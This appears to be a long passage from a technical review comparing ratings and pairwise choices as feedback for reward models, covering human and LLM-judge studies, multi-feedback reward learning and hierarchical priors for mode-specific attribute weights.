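Ratings and choices can conflict more for chatbot replies than for damaged images, because a reply has no undamaged original to compare it with and people may care about its accuracy, its style and how well it follows instructions. In an early measurement, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that ratings and choices disagreed on about 60% of pairs.

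Bansal and colleagues had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five replies to each of about 5,200 instructions. The human part of the study used 500 pairs of these replies. Thirteen crowd workers rated single replies from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw both replies in a pair and picked the better one or called them equal, an option they were told to use sparingly. Four workers answered each question, and Bansal and colleagues combined three of the answers. They then checked whether the higher-rated reply was also the one that people chose.

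| | Called equal | Chose reply 1 | Chose reply 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| Reply 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| Reply 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| Total | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | |

Ratings and choices disagreed on 59.4% of pairs. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged 42,000 pairs both ways, its ratings and choices disagreed on 58%. (The text of the paper swaps these two figures.) In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and choices disagreed on 50% of pairs.

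### Ties and true reversals

Most of this disagreement involves ties. In 45.0% of the pairs judged by people, one kind of feedback produced a winner and the other a tie. Only 14.2% were strict reversals, in which people rated one reply higher and chose the other. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 49.1% and 8.9%. A link model with cutpoints can explain many of the ties, since two replies of slightly different quality can both be rated 5.

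Coarse scales explain only part of the disagreement. Ratings, choices or both must also have been very noisy. If workers gave equal ratings mainly to outputs of similar quality, they should also have called those pairs equal more often when choosing. They called 33% of them equal, compared with 30% of the other pairs, a difference that could easily be chance. Overall, ratings and choices agreed on 40.6% of pairs, not far above the 33% expected if they were completely unrelated.

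Strict reversals make up about a third of the pairs in which both modes produced a winner. How much of that is due to the mode depends on how often people disagree when the mode stays the same. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's choices with the majority of the other three, counting half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scored in the same way, the table above gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and choices, so switching to ratings caused about as much disagreement as switching to another worker. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the ratings and the choices each combine three people's answers, which removes some noise. Two groups of three choosers would probably agree more than 62.7% of the time, so the mode may have a modest effect.

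Individuals also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot replies again after three days. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called it much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

In a further test, Bansal and colleagues collected ratings while showing both replies at once. These ratings ordered the replies differently from separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs, although both used the same scale. Seeing the replies together may matter as much as whether people rate or choose, or all three sets of answers may simply be noisy.

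A reversal in these data can also depend on a single vote. In one example from the paper, two of three workers chose reply 1 over reply 2. Three others rated reply 1 at 6, 7 and 5, and three rated reply 2 at 7, 6 and 7. The averages, 6.0 and 6.7, round to 6 and 7, so reply 2 rated higher and the pair counts as a reversal. It would not have counted if one of the two workers who chose reply 1 had chosen reply 2. Because different people gave the ratings and made the choices, even a clear reversal would not show that any individual's preference had changed.

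Bansal and colleagues suspect that people look for different qualities when rating replies than when choosing between them. They write that raters reward dense replies while choosers reward accuracy, but one of their examples shows nearly the opposite. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question under strict rules. Two of three choosers preferred the more elaborate reply, and one of them called the other reply boring. Raters gave the elaborate reply 2 out of 7 because it broke the rules, and gave the other reply 4. Length made no difference, since chosen and rejected replies both averaged 49.5 words. The study therefore doesn't identify a quality that consistently matters more in either rating or choosing.

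### Reward models trained in one mode and judged in another

Noise in individual ratings and choices partly averages out when a reward model learns from thousands of them, but a systematic difference between the two kinds of feedback remains. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca replies to each of 553 new instructions. Human judges then compared these picks with replies from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

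When the judges chose between replies, ordinary Alpaca replies won 33.9% of the time, replies picked by the ratings-trained model won 39.2%, and replies picked by the choice-trained model won 45.1%. The choice-trained model's clear advantage disappeared when the judges rated replies instead. Its picks improved on ordinary replies by 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 points for the ratings-trained model's picks.

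The two reward models also used different training formulas, which could have caused the difference. Bansal and colleagues therefore turned the ratings into choices and trained both models with the same formula, this time starting from a different language model. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the win rates were:

| | Trained on ratings | Trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by ratings | 46.0% | 42.0% |
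| Judged by choices | 45.0% | 47.3% |

Each model did better when judged by the kind of feedback it was trained on. If both kinds reflected a single reward, the model that had learned it better should normally win under both. This result is better evidence than the 60% figure that ratings and choices differ systematically, but it is not conclusive. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about two points. GPT-3.5 also provided both the training feedback and these judgments, so the effect may be partly specific to GPT-3.5.

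### The same people rating and choosing

Disagreement is much smaller when the same people do both tasks in one sitting. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators saw two replies and rated each on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities. They then said which reply was better and by how much, with no option to call them equally good. The strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the gap in helpfulness ratings. When the two helpfulness ratings were equal, annotators still agreed on a preference in 45.5% of pairs, as a link model with cutpoints would predict.

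This design probably understates the conflict. The annotators had just written down their ratings and could easily make their choices match. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also used only the three most similar preferences for each pair and discarded the pairs on which those three differed widely. Bansal and colleagues' design probably overstates the conflict, because it adds differences between people to any difference between ratings and choices.

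Experts also agree with one another more when they compare items than when they rate them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues had 15 experts rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. On a measure where 1 means that all experts rank the paintings identically, agreement was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. Agreement was still higher with comparisons when both methods used the same number of judgements. Zhao and colleagues report that *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) also found higher agreement when people assessed translations side by side. Less noise in comparisons would explain both results, even if people value the same things when they rate and when they compare.

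### Language models as judges

Developers now often use language models in place of human judges, and these models show the same mixture of ties and reversals. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had models score replies from 1 to 5 and also compare them. They counted a conflict whenever the scores and the comparison disagreed, including when only one of them gave a tie. The conflict rate was 23% for Llama-3.1-70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

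They then used a 100-point scale and replaced the single score with an average of all possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each. This reduced the rates to 15%, 23% and 29%. A coarse scale therefore accounts for some of the conflict, but the rest may include ties in the comparisons as well as reversals.

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored single replies from 1 to 5. It gave the higher score to the reply that GPT-4 preferred in 50.1% of pairs, or 92.6% if ties count as agreement. So 42.5% of pairs were ties and only 7.4% were reversals, some of which must reflect differences between the two models.

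Ties can be common even on a longer scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. When asked directly which of two replies was better, it almost always picked one.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models score and compare 29 pairs of good answers, repeating each task 50 times. A single comparison differed from the model's most common verdict 13.6% of the time. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for one model and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices can exaggerate weak or non-existent differences. But a single reward could produce the same pattern if the rating scale compresses differences between good answers near the top. A sharper test would be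 to check whether, on each question, the answer that usually wins the comparison also has the higher average score.

Close pairs cause much of the inconsistency and disagreement in all these studies. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a judge's inconsistency and its disagreement with people both depend on how close the two replies are, and that the comparisons that cause most of the inconsistency often matter least for ranking the models that wrote the replies.

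### Confident, wordy and flattering replies

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence, in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, that an attribute can count for more in one kind of feedback than in the other. They recorded which of two replies a judge model preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing reply in a different style while keeping its content. The table shows how often the rewrite changed the judge's preference, averaged over four Llama and Qwen judges.

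| Style of the rewrite | Scores | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordy | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Flattering | 9.7% | 34.9% |

Ties could explain part of this gap. When two replies followed the instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. A slight preference for one reply's style can decide a choice between two nearly equal replies without changing either score.

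In another experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, one reply followed every formatting instruction, and the other broke one, two or three but had a confident tone. The judges were told to assess only whether the replies followed the format. Adding the confident tone hardly changed how often they scored the correct reply higher, but it made them choose that reply much less often in comparisons, especially when the other reply broke only one or two instructions. A monotone link cannot explain a judge that scores the correct reply higher but chooses the confident one. Random variation is also an unlikely cause, because the researchers calculated the verdicts from the models' probabilities instead of sampling single answers.

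This looks like reweighting, with tone counting for more in choices. In the laboratory experiments on the prominence effect, people gave the more important attribute more weight when they chose. These language-model judges did the opposite, although they knew which criterion mattered. A given kind of feedback may therefore not shift the weights of people and language models in the same direction.

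### Contradictions within one mode

As part of their argument that annotation may not measure preferences, Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether people are consistent when the kind of feedback stays the same. They used two datasets with 100-point scales: PRISM, in which people rated chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which they rated how harmful a prompt was. They used a program to find similar items rated by the same person, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. Ratings were inconsistent in 20% of 683 cases in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm, and a reworded version at 0.

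The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a difference in their ratings could be correct. For the three pairs with the same meaning, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements rather than being symmetric noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

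But a limited scale could produce the same pattern. Someone who answers at random averages about 50, so they will look permissive if most prompts deserve a higher rating. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent by 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve the reward model.

All these answers were ratings, so the results concern consistency in general and are weaker evidence about feedback modes. They show how often people contradict themselves when the mode stays the same.

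## Reward-learning experiments with several kinds of feedback

Researchers who train AI systems on several kinds of feedback have mostly handled the differences between them by adjusting the noise. Ghosal and colleagues argued early on that each kind should have its own noise level, or temperature, and tested the idea on simulated people and seven real people.

### A temperature for each mode

Ghosal and colleagues used a grid of 100 squares in four colours. The reward gave each colour a value, and an agent crossed the grid towards a goal in one corner. People could demonstrate a path, compare two paths, or stop the agent partway along a path. A program inferred the colour values from five pieces of feedback. The researchers scored the inferred values by their regret, which is 0 if acting on them earns as much as acting on the true values, and 1 if it earns no more than moving at random.

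To estimate β for each kind of feedback, the researchers gave the person a known set of colour values, asked for feedback based on those values, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. They used four known sets, with five pieces of feedback on each. When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann rule, the fitted β led to almost the same regret as the true one. The common default of β = 1 did much worse when people's feedback was very noisy.

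Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. Suppose a person mistakenly picks a path whose true reward is 1 lower than the alternative's. Under the true reward, this mistake has a probability of 27% if β is 1, but only 0.7% if β is 5, so at the higher β the program treats a slip as strong evidence against the true reward. A β that is too low mainly makes the program less confident. Ghosal and colleagues also argue that if a person never errs, the true reward is a best fit at any β, but their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule. With the denominator included, a reward that puts the chosen path further ahead can fit better than the true one.

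Setting β too low can also hurt learning when the program chooses which feedback to ask for. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, and using the correct values to select questions made a large difference. Even when all modes had the same β, demonstrations revealed more than comparisons when it was high but less when it was low, because a noisy person who can take any path often takes an uninformative one.

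Some simulated people had systematic biases. When demonstrators cared too little about later rewards and too much about the best moment, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a full model of the biases. Fitting β did not help with demonstrators who were too optimistic about where their moves would lead. This bias affects demonstrations but not comparisons between two finished paths, so people can pursue the same reward in both modes and still make different systematic errors. Lowering β makes the program rely less on a biased mode without correcting the bias.

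The seven real participants each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons, spread over five sets of colour values. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made demonstrating hard by having the agent take six steps a second and keep sliding if the participant pressed nothing. Fitting β instead of assuming β = 1 improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the program chose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so these p-values may overstate the evidence. The study also did not test one fitted β for both kinds of feedback, so part of the gain may come from fitting β at all rather than from fitting it separately for each.

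The screen displayed the colour values throughout, so participants followed the same instructions in both modes. The study therefore could not test whether people want different things when they demonstrate and when they compare. Ghosal and colleagues fitted only β, but because the true values were known, they could also have fitted colour weights to each mode and checked whether people neglected some colours when they had to steer quickly.

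Later work has often kept the same structure. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) models human feedback with one set of reward weights and a rationality parameter, β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that rationality depends on the particular replies a person sees, not only on the situation. Letting β vary from reply to reply changes how often the model predicts people will choose the worse reply, but as long as β stays positive, the predicted rate stays below half.

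### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, moved from a grid to ten simulated environments: six walking, running or swimming robots, a robot arm and three driving tasks. A program generated six kinds of feedback:

- ratings of short clips from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two clips
- demonstrations by an expert agent
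- corrections, which replace a clip with a better one
- descriptions, which give a value to a cluster of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between two such clusters

For the ratings, the program calculated each clip's return, meaning its total reward discounted for time, and divided the range of returns into ten bins of equal width. If returns ran from 0 to 200, a clip with a return of 130 would get a 7. Metz and colleagues thus fixed a monotone link between return and rating in advance, and it is linear apart from the rounding. To simulate mistakes, they added a normally distributed error to each rating, cut off at the ends of the scale. For comparisons, they perturbed the underlying rewards, so mistakes mostly affected clips of similar quality.

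A separate reward model was trained on each kind of feedback, and agents were then trained on each reward model. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally produced the best agents, but demonstrations did better for the swimming robot. Noise did less damage to reward models trained on descriptions than to those trained on ratings or comparisons. However, each description was an average of true rewards over a whole cluster, which would be hard to get from people.

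Averaging the six reward models had mixed results. The average did as well as the best single kind of feedback for one running robot, but no better than a typical single kind for one of the walking robots. Baur and colleagues, a team that includes Metz, later replaced the average with one shared reward and a separate probability formula for each kind of feedback. In their formula for emergency stops, the chance of a stop rises with the value that the agent's poor moves have lost so far.

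Like the simulations described earlier, these experiments cannot reveal a response-mode effect, because the program calculates ratings and comparisons from the same true reward. Separate attribute weights fitted to the ratings and comparisons would be proportional, apart from estimation error. A researcher could build in an effect, for example by having simulated raters penalise wasted effort twice as heavily as simulated choosers. That would show how much worse a pooled model performs if people behave this way, but not whether they do.

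In the simulations, reward models trained on demonstrations or corrections correlated much less with the true reward than the others did, even though the expert was trained on that same reward. Two reward models trained on different kinds of human feedback can therefore disagree even if people want the same thing in both cases.

Human ratings are also less regular than simulated ones. In a study of eight people, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. They may have been inconsistent or cared about something the programmed reward left out. Agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings.

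### Adding losses for scores and comparisons

A reward model for chatbot replies is usually a language model that turns a prompt and a reply into a long list of numbers, called features. An output head then combines the features into a reward. For scores, engineers train the model to minimise the squared error (y_i − r_i)². For comparisons, they minimise −log σ(r_i − r_j), where i is the preferred reply. The simplest way to use both is to add the two losses:

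−Σ log σ(r_i − r_j) + λ Σ (y_i − r_i)².

This is the noise-only model with β_c fixed at 1 and λ in place of 1/(2s_r²). It implies that a reply that deserves one point more than another is chosen over it 73% of the time. If the true figure is 90%, β_c should be 2.2, and with β_c fixed at 1 the model needs larger gaps between rewards to fit the choices, which worsens its fit to the ratings. Tuning λ only changes whether the model fits the ratings or the choices badly. An analyst can avoid the problem by estimating β_c, or by giving the ratings their own slope and offset, as the image-quality studies did.

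Wang and colleagues could compare the two losses fairly because their HelpSteer2-Preference data contain both ratings and preferences for the same replies. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must pick the better of two replies.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparison loss | 91.5 |
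| Comparison loss, multiplied by the strength of the preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then the strength-weighted comparison loss | 93.7 |

The scores of 93.0 and 92.7 are too close to separate, since sampling error alone is about half a point. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher score in the last row to complementary information in the two kinds of answers. But more answers about a single reward would also raise the score, so the gain does not show that people value different things when they rate and when they choose.

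Training on ratings and then on comparisons also discards the scale of the ratings. The ratings-trained model's scores typically lie between 0 and 4, as the ratings do, but the final model's rewards ran from −33.5 to 2.7.

### Separate output heads

Other designs give each kind of feedback its own head. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that first learns to predict ratings of several attributes. Its developers then freeze that part and use comparisons to learn each attribute's weight.

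Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, present SMORM, a model with one head for comparisons and one for each rated attribute, such as helpfulness or verbosity. All the heads use the same features and are trained together.

If f_k(i) is feature k of reply i, a comparison head and a rating head calculate

choice reward = Σ_k w_Ck f_k(i)

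expected rating = a + Σ_k w_Rk f_k(i).

This is the reweighting model with features in place of attributes, and the two sets of weights can differ freely. The noise-only model and the link model with a straight line are special cases in which the weights are proportional: w_Ck = c·w_Rk for every k, with c > 0. With K features, proportionality imposes K − 1 restrictions, as in Swait and Louviere's test for surveys, but K is often in the thousands for language models rather than the handful typical of surveys.

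Separate heads allow even more than different weights, because training also shapes the features. Take the earlier case of people who choose between two chatbot answers by a weighted sum of accuracy and style but rate them by multiplying accuracy by style. If the network learns accuracy, style and their product as three features, both rules become weighted sums:

| | Accuracy | Style | Accuracy × style |
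|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the comparison head | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Weights in the rating head | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The design therefore also covers the process-change model. In the extreme case, one feature could hold the choice reward and another the expected rating, so the two modes would have nothing in common. Only the limits of the network and the data prevent this.

Engineers normally train a chatbot on a single number per reply, so they have to decide which heads to use. Zhang and colleagues offer three options: the comparison head, the average of the attribute heads, or the average of both. These resemble the earlier conventions of treating choices as true, treating ratings as true, and taking the midpoint. Fit to the data cannot determine which option is right. The heads in SMORM also predict answers to different questions, since a verbosity rating is not an overall judgement. A gap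 between heads could therefore come from the question rather than the kind of feedback.

Training the comparison and attribute heads together improved both. With a small Gemma model, the comparison head's RewardBench score rose from 64.2 to 71.0, and the attribute heads' score rose from 55.8 to 65.4. With a larger Mistral model, the attribute heads' score rose from 66.0 to 79.9. Shared features can therefore be useful even if the weights differ.

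Zhang and colleagues also prove that a reply's average attribute score is at least c times its comparison reward, minus a constant ε. This does not guarantee that the heads agree, because the proof assumes bounded features, and some ε then satisfies the inequality for any two sets of weights. When one reply has a higher comparison reward than another, the lower bound on its average attribute score is also higher, but the score itself can still be lower.

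### Ordinal reward models

Several 2026 models treat scores as ordered categories instead of quantities. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) does this for answers such as "slightly better" and "much better". Its link for graded comparisons is a set of thresholds on the difference between two rewards, so a small difference counts as a slight preference and a large one as a strong preference. The paper learns the thresholds together with the reward and, for comparison, also fits them to finished reward models.

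*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each reply a probability for every possible rating, instead of a single reward. The probability that people prefer A to B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B:

P(A over B) = Σ_s p_A(s) · P(rating of B < s).

The model can learn these probabilities from comparisons alone. Labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" then tie the ratings to absolute quality. Adding the labels changed the average score on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, so they mainly help with interpreting the ratings.

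Each reply has its own spread of ratings, so B can have the higher average even if A wins most comparisons, as in the earlier example of a bet with occasional high prices. But if people's ratings are independent draws from the same distributions, A also gets the higher rating most of the time, so the model still can't produce a majority reversal.

Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra (2026), in *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences*, model a person's ratings together, including how the rating of one item depends on the ratings of others. They show that with only two rating levels and independent ratings, a version of the Bradley–Terry model with ties follows. They also prove that with three or more levels, replacing ratings with a ranking always loses information. For example, rating two films 1 and 4 gives the same ranking as rating them 3 and 4.

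Chen and colleagues tested the model on 234 people who had rated the same five films. It predicted the order of films for new people better than a standard ranking model, especially for close pairs. However, breaking ties in a fixed order put the ranking model at a disadvantage in the main comparison. More importantly, the study derived every comparison from the ratings and observed no actual choices between films, so it assumes that people would choose whichever film they rate higher.

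Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, combine separately collected scores and comparisons from GPT-4 rather than from human judges. Their model gives each chatbot one ability, and adds thresholds for the scores and terms for the judge's biases. In the comparisons, a reply one standard deviation longer than an equally good one won about 54% of the time. The model has a length term for comparisons but not for scores. By the earlier argument about offsets that depend on an attribute, that makes it a reweighting model for length, although Katoch and colleagues present the term as a correction for bias. They do not test whether length also affects the scores.

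### The comparison that is missing

No reward-learning study appears to have fitted noise-only, link and reweighting models to the same human answers. The study of Dutch yoghurt buyers comes closest, but it was a consumer survey with seven attributes. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on one kind of feedback and evaluated them on another, but did not fit a joint model. Wang and colleagues compared loss functions rather than these three kinds of model.

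The experiment would need the same people to rate and choose between the same replies, in separate sessions so that they could not simply copy their earlier answers. They would have to repeat some questions within each mode, to show how much they disagree with themselves. The replies should vary accuracy and style independently, for instance by rewriting each one in several styles. The analyst could then fit four models to the answers:

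| Model | Reward | What can differ between modes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-only | One head | Temperature or error variance |
| Link | One head | Also a monotone curve or cutpoints |
| Reweighting | Weighted sum of measured attributes | Also the weight of each attribute |
| Separate heads | Learned features | Also the weight of every feature |

If the link model predicted new answers as well as the two models below it, the analyst would have no reason to give the modes different weights. If separate heads did better than reweighting, people might be combining the attributes by different rules, or the list of measured attributes might be incomplete. The models with more parameters would need priors or other limits, because otherwise they could fit noise and predict new answers worse.

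Researchers could start with HelpSteer2-Preference, though its annotators rated both replies just before choosing between them. Helpfulness ratings are noisy, so anything else related to the true reward will improve a prediction of choices based on them, even if a single reward lies behind both ratings and choices. So if verbosity ratings improve that prediction, it doesn't follow that verbosity counts for more in choices than in ratings. A sound test would estimate the reward from ratings and choices together, and would use attributes that do not come from the same annotators, such as the number of words or a separate count of factual errors.

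## Priors and prediction tests that keep mode parameters in check

An analyst does not have to choose between one set of weights for every mode and a separate set for each. In a hierarchical model, the weight of attribute k in mode m is

w_mk = w_k + δ_mk, where δ_mk ~ N(0, τ²).

w_k is the shared weight, δ_mk is mode m's deviation from it, and the spread τ sets how large deviations usually are. Each mode keeps its own temperature, and the weights in each mode sum to one so that a difference in noise cannot be mistaken for a difference in weights. If τ is 0, every deviation is 0, which gives the noise-only model with free temperatures. Intermediate values give partial pooling, and if τ is very large, the modes hardly influence one another, so the result is close to a separate model for each.

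Take the two chatbot answers again, where A is more accurate and B has more style. Suppose that the shared weight of style is 0.30 and that the ratings alone put it at 0.60. The estimated deviation d is then 0.30, and let its standard error s be 0.15. If τ is 0.10 and the analyst knows the shared weight, her best estimate of the deviation is

d · τ² / (τ² + s²) = 0.30 × 0.0100 / (0.0100 + 0.0225) ≈ 0.09.

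The model treats the other 0.21 as sampling error. With nine times as many ratings, the standard error would fall to 0.05 and the estimate would rise to 0.24.

This shrinkage can hide a real reversal. B overtakes A once the weight of style exceeds 0.375. With τ at 0.10, the model estimates the style weight in the ratings at 0.39, so B narrowly wins there. With τ at 0.05, the estimate falls to 0.33 and the model ranks A first in both modes, although the raw ratings favour B. Nine times as many ratings would raise that estimate to 0.45 and put B first in the ratings again. The model therefore needs more ratings to detect a reversal when τ is small, and it cannot detect one when τ is exactly 0.

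### Priors for offsets, curves and single attributes

A constant offset for a whole mode cannot change the order of the options, so a loose prior on it does little harm. Offsets that vary from option to option are riskier, because the ratings contribute nothing to the reward if these offsets are completely free. Suppose the analyst instead draws each one from a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread τ_o. The average of n ratings then measures an option's reward with a standard error of

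√(τ_o² + s_r²/n).

If τ_o is 0.2 and a single rating has an error of 0.5, a hundred ratings give a standard error of 0.21, and more ratings cannot reduce it below 0.2.

For a curved link, the analyst can use a monotone spline, a curve made of joined pieces that never slope downwards. In the simplest version the pieces are straight and piece j has the slope

c_j = c · exp(u_j), where u_j ~ N(0, ω²).

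The exponential keeps every slope positive. The link is a straight line when ω is 0, and when ω is 0.5 a typical piece is steeper or flatter than that line by a factor of about 1.6. Baur and colleagues note that their method can also infer rating cutpoints and temperatures under plausible priors, so engineers don't have to fix them in advance. In a process-change model, the analyst can add a term γ_m·x_1·x_2 for the product of two attributes, with a prior that pulls γ_m towards 0, the value at which people only add the attributes.

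The normal prior shrinks all deviations by the same proportion. That suits an analyst who expects many small differences between modes, but she may instead expect one or two large ones, for instance if only length counts for more in comparisons. A sparse prior fits that expectation better. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at 0 and heavier tails than the normal, and the most probable deviation under it is

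the larger of |d| − s²/b and 0, with the sign of d,

where b is the average size of a deviation. The table compares the two priors when s is 0.15 and both τ and b are 0.10.

| Estimated deviation | Normal prior | Laplace prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Chen and colleagues use the equivalent penalty in their model of film ratings, to remove weak links between the ratings of different films.

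Health surveys give some reason to expect only a few parameters to differ between kinds of feedback. Karim, Craig and Groothuis-Oudshoorn (2022), in *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, asked 380 Dutch adults to choose between pairs of health states and to pick the best and worst feature of a single state. After they allowed for different noise in the two tasks, only 4 of 20 coefficients differed significantly. The values of all 3,125 possible states had a correlation of 0.92 between the tasks, though a stricter measure that requires equal values gave 0.77. However, the largest difference between coefficients was not significant. The step from slight to moderate problems with usual activities lowered a state's value by 0.024 in the paired choices and raised it by 0.078 in the other task. A significance test can therefore miss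 a large difference when the estimate is imprecise, and a sparse prior would have the same difficulty.

### How little two modes reveal about τ

Each mode provides one deviation per attribute, so an analyst with two modes must estimate a spread from two numbers. Suppose the estimated weight of style is 0.30 from choices (standard error 0.02) and 0.60 from ratings (standard error 0.06). The gap is far too large for a τ of 0. The best-fitting value is 0.21, but every value from about 0.10 to 0.65 has at least roughly half its likelihood.

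Medical statisticians face the same problem when they pool a few clinical trials. In *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) studied pools of two to five trials. They point out that a prior giving equal weight to every value of the heterogeneity parameter τ from zero to infinity needs at least three trials. With two, the likelihood falls only in proportion to 1/τ when τ is large, so the area under the curve is infinite and there is no usable posterior. Even with a sensible prior, the posterior for τ can closely resemble the prior.

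Picking the single best-fitting τ does not avoid the problem. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) explains that such estimates are often zero when there are few studies, and that a proper prior (one with a total probability of one) prevents this. An analyst who skips the prior can therefore end up with the noise-only model by accident.

*Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) recommends half-normal priors for τ, which are the positive half of a bell curve. Its suggested widths of 0.5 and 1.0 are for the logarithm of an odds ratio and do not apply to weights that add up to one. The analyst can choose a width by judging how far apart two modes' weights could plausibly be. Their difference has a standard deviation of √2·τ. If she is 95% sure that the difference is smaller than 0.30 in size, then 1.96 × √2 × τ = 0.30 and τ is about 0.11.

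Some priors avoid this judgement by using the standard errors in the data. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (2017) describes one that makes every value of the fraction τ²/(τ² + s_0²) equally likely, where s_0 is a typical standard error. It gives τ an even chance of being above or below s_0. Collecting more ratings lowers s_0 and so shifts the prior towards smaller τ, but the size of a survey should not change anyone's prior belief about how rating affects attention.

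Sharing one τ across attributes gives more data to estimate it from, since ten attributes in three modes give 30 deviations instead of three. But it assumes that every attribute is about equally prone to mode effects, and the laboratory evidence on prominence and on matching units counts against that.

### The average of the modes as the true reward

A prior centred on zero resolves the ambiguity between shared weights and deviations by assuming that the true reward is an average of the modes. With normal priors, each mode counts towards this average in proportion to 1/(s² + τ²). When τ is small, the mode with the more precise estimate dominates. As Röver and colleagues note, a larger τ moves the result towards a plain average.

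The choice of τ can determine which answer a chatbot learns to give. The table uses the same estimates as before (0.30 ± 0.02 from choices and 0.60 ± 0.06 from ratings) and a flat prior on the shared weight.

| τ | Shared weight of style | Reward of A | Reward of B | Probability that A ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 99% |
| 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 31% |
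| 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 24% |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 37% |

The order switches when τ is about 0.035. At τ = 0, the model's probability that A is better is close to 1, even though the two modes contradict each other. Reporting only one row hides how much the result depends on the prior, so an analyst should report the reward for a range of τ values and state where any important ranking changes. Röver and colleagues suggest a convenient way to do this for priors, which is to keep the shape fixed and vary only the width.

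The average also depends on which modes the study includes. Suppose every mode gives a precise estimate, 0.30 from each kind of choice and 0.60 from each kind of rating. With one choice task and one rating task, the average is 0.45, which favours B. With four choice tasks and one rating task, it is 0.36, which favours A. A Laplace prior moves the shared weight towards the median, so the more numerous kind of task determines the result. With only one task of each kind, all values from 0.30 to 0.60 fit that prior equally well.

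The analyst can fix the choice deviations at zero and let only the ratings deviate, instead of averaging, which makes her trust in choices explicit. Marshall and Bradlow (2002), in *A unified approach to conjoint analysis models*, also give sources different roles. They use one source to form a prior for the attribute weights, then update it with ratings, rankings or choices of complete products. The second source can therefore correct the first, but both still measure the same weights.

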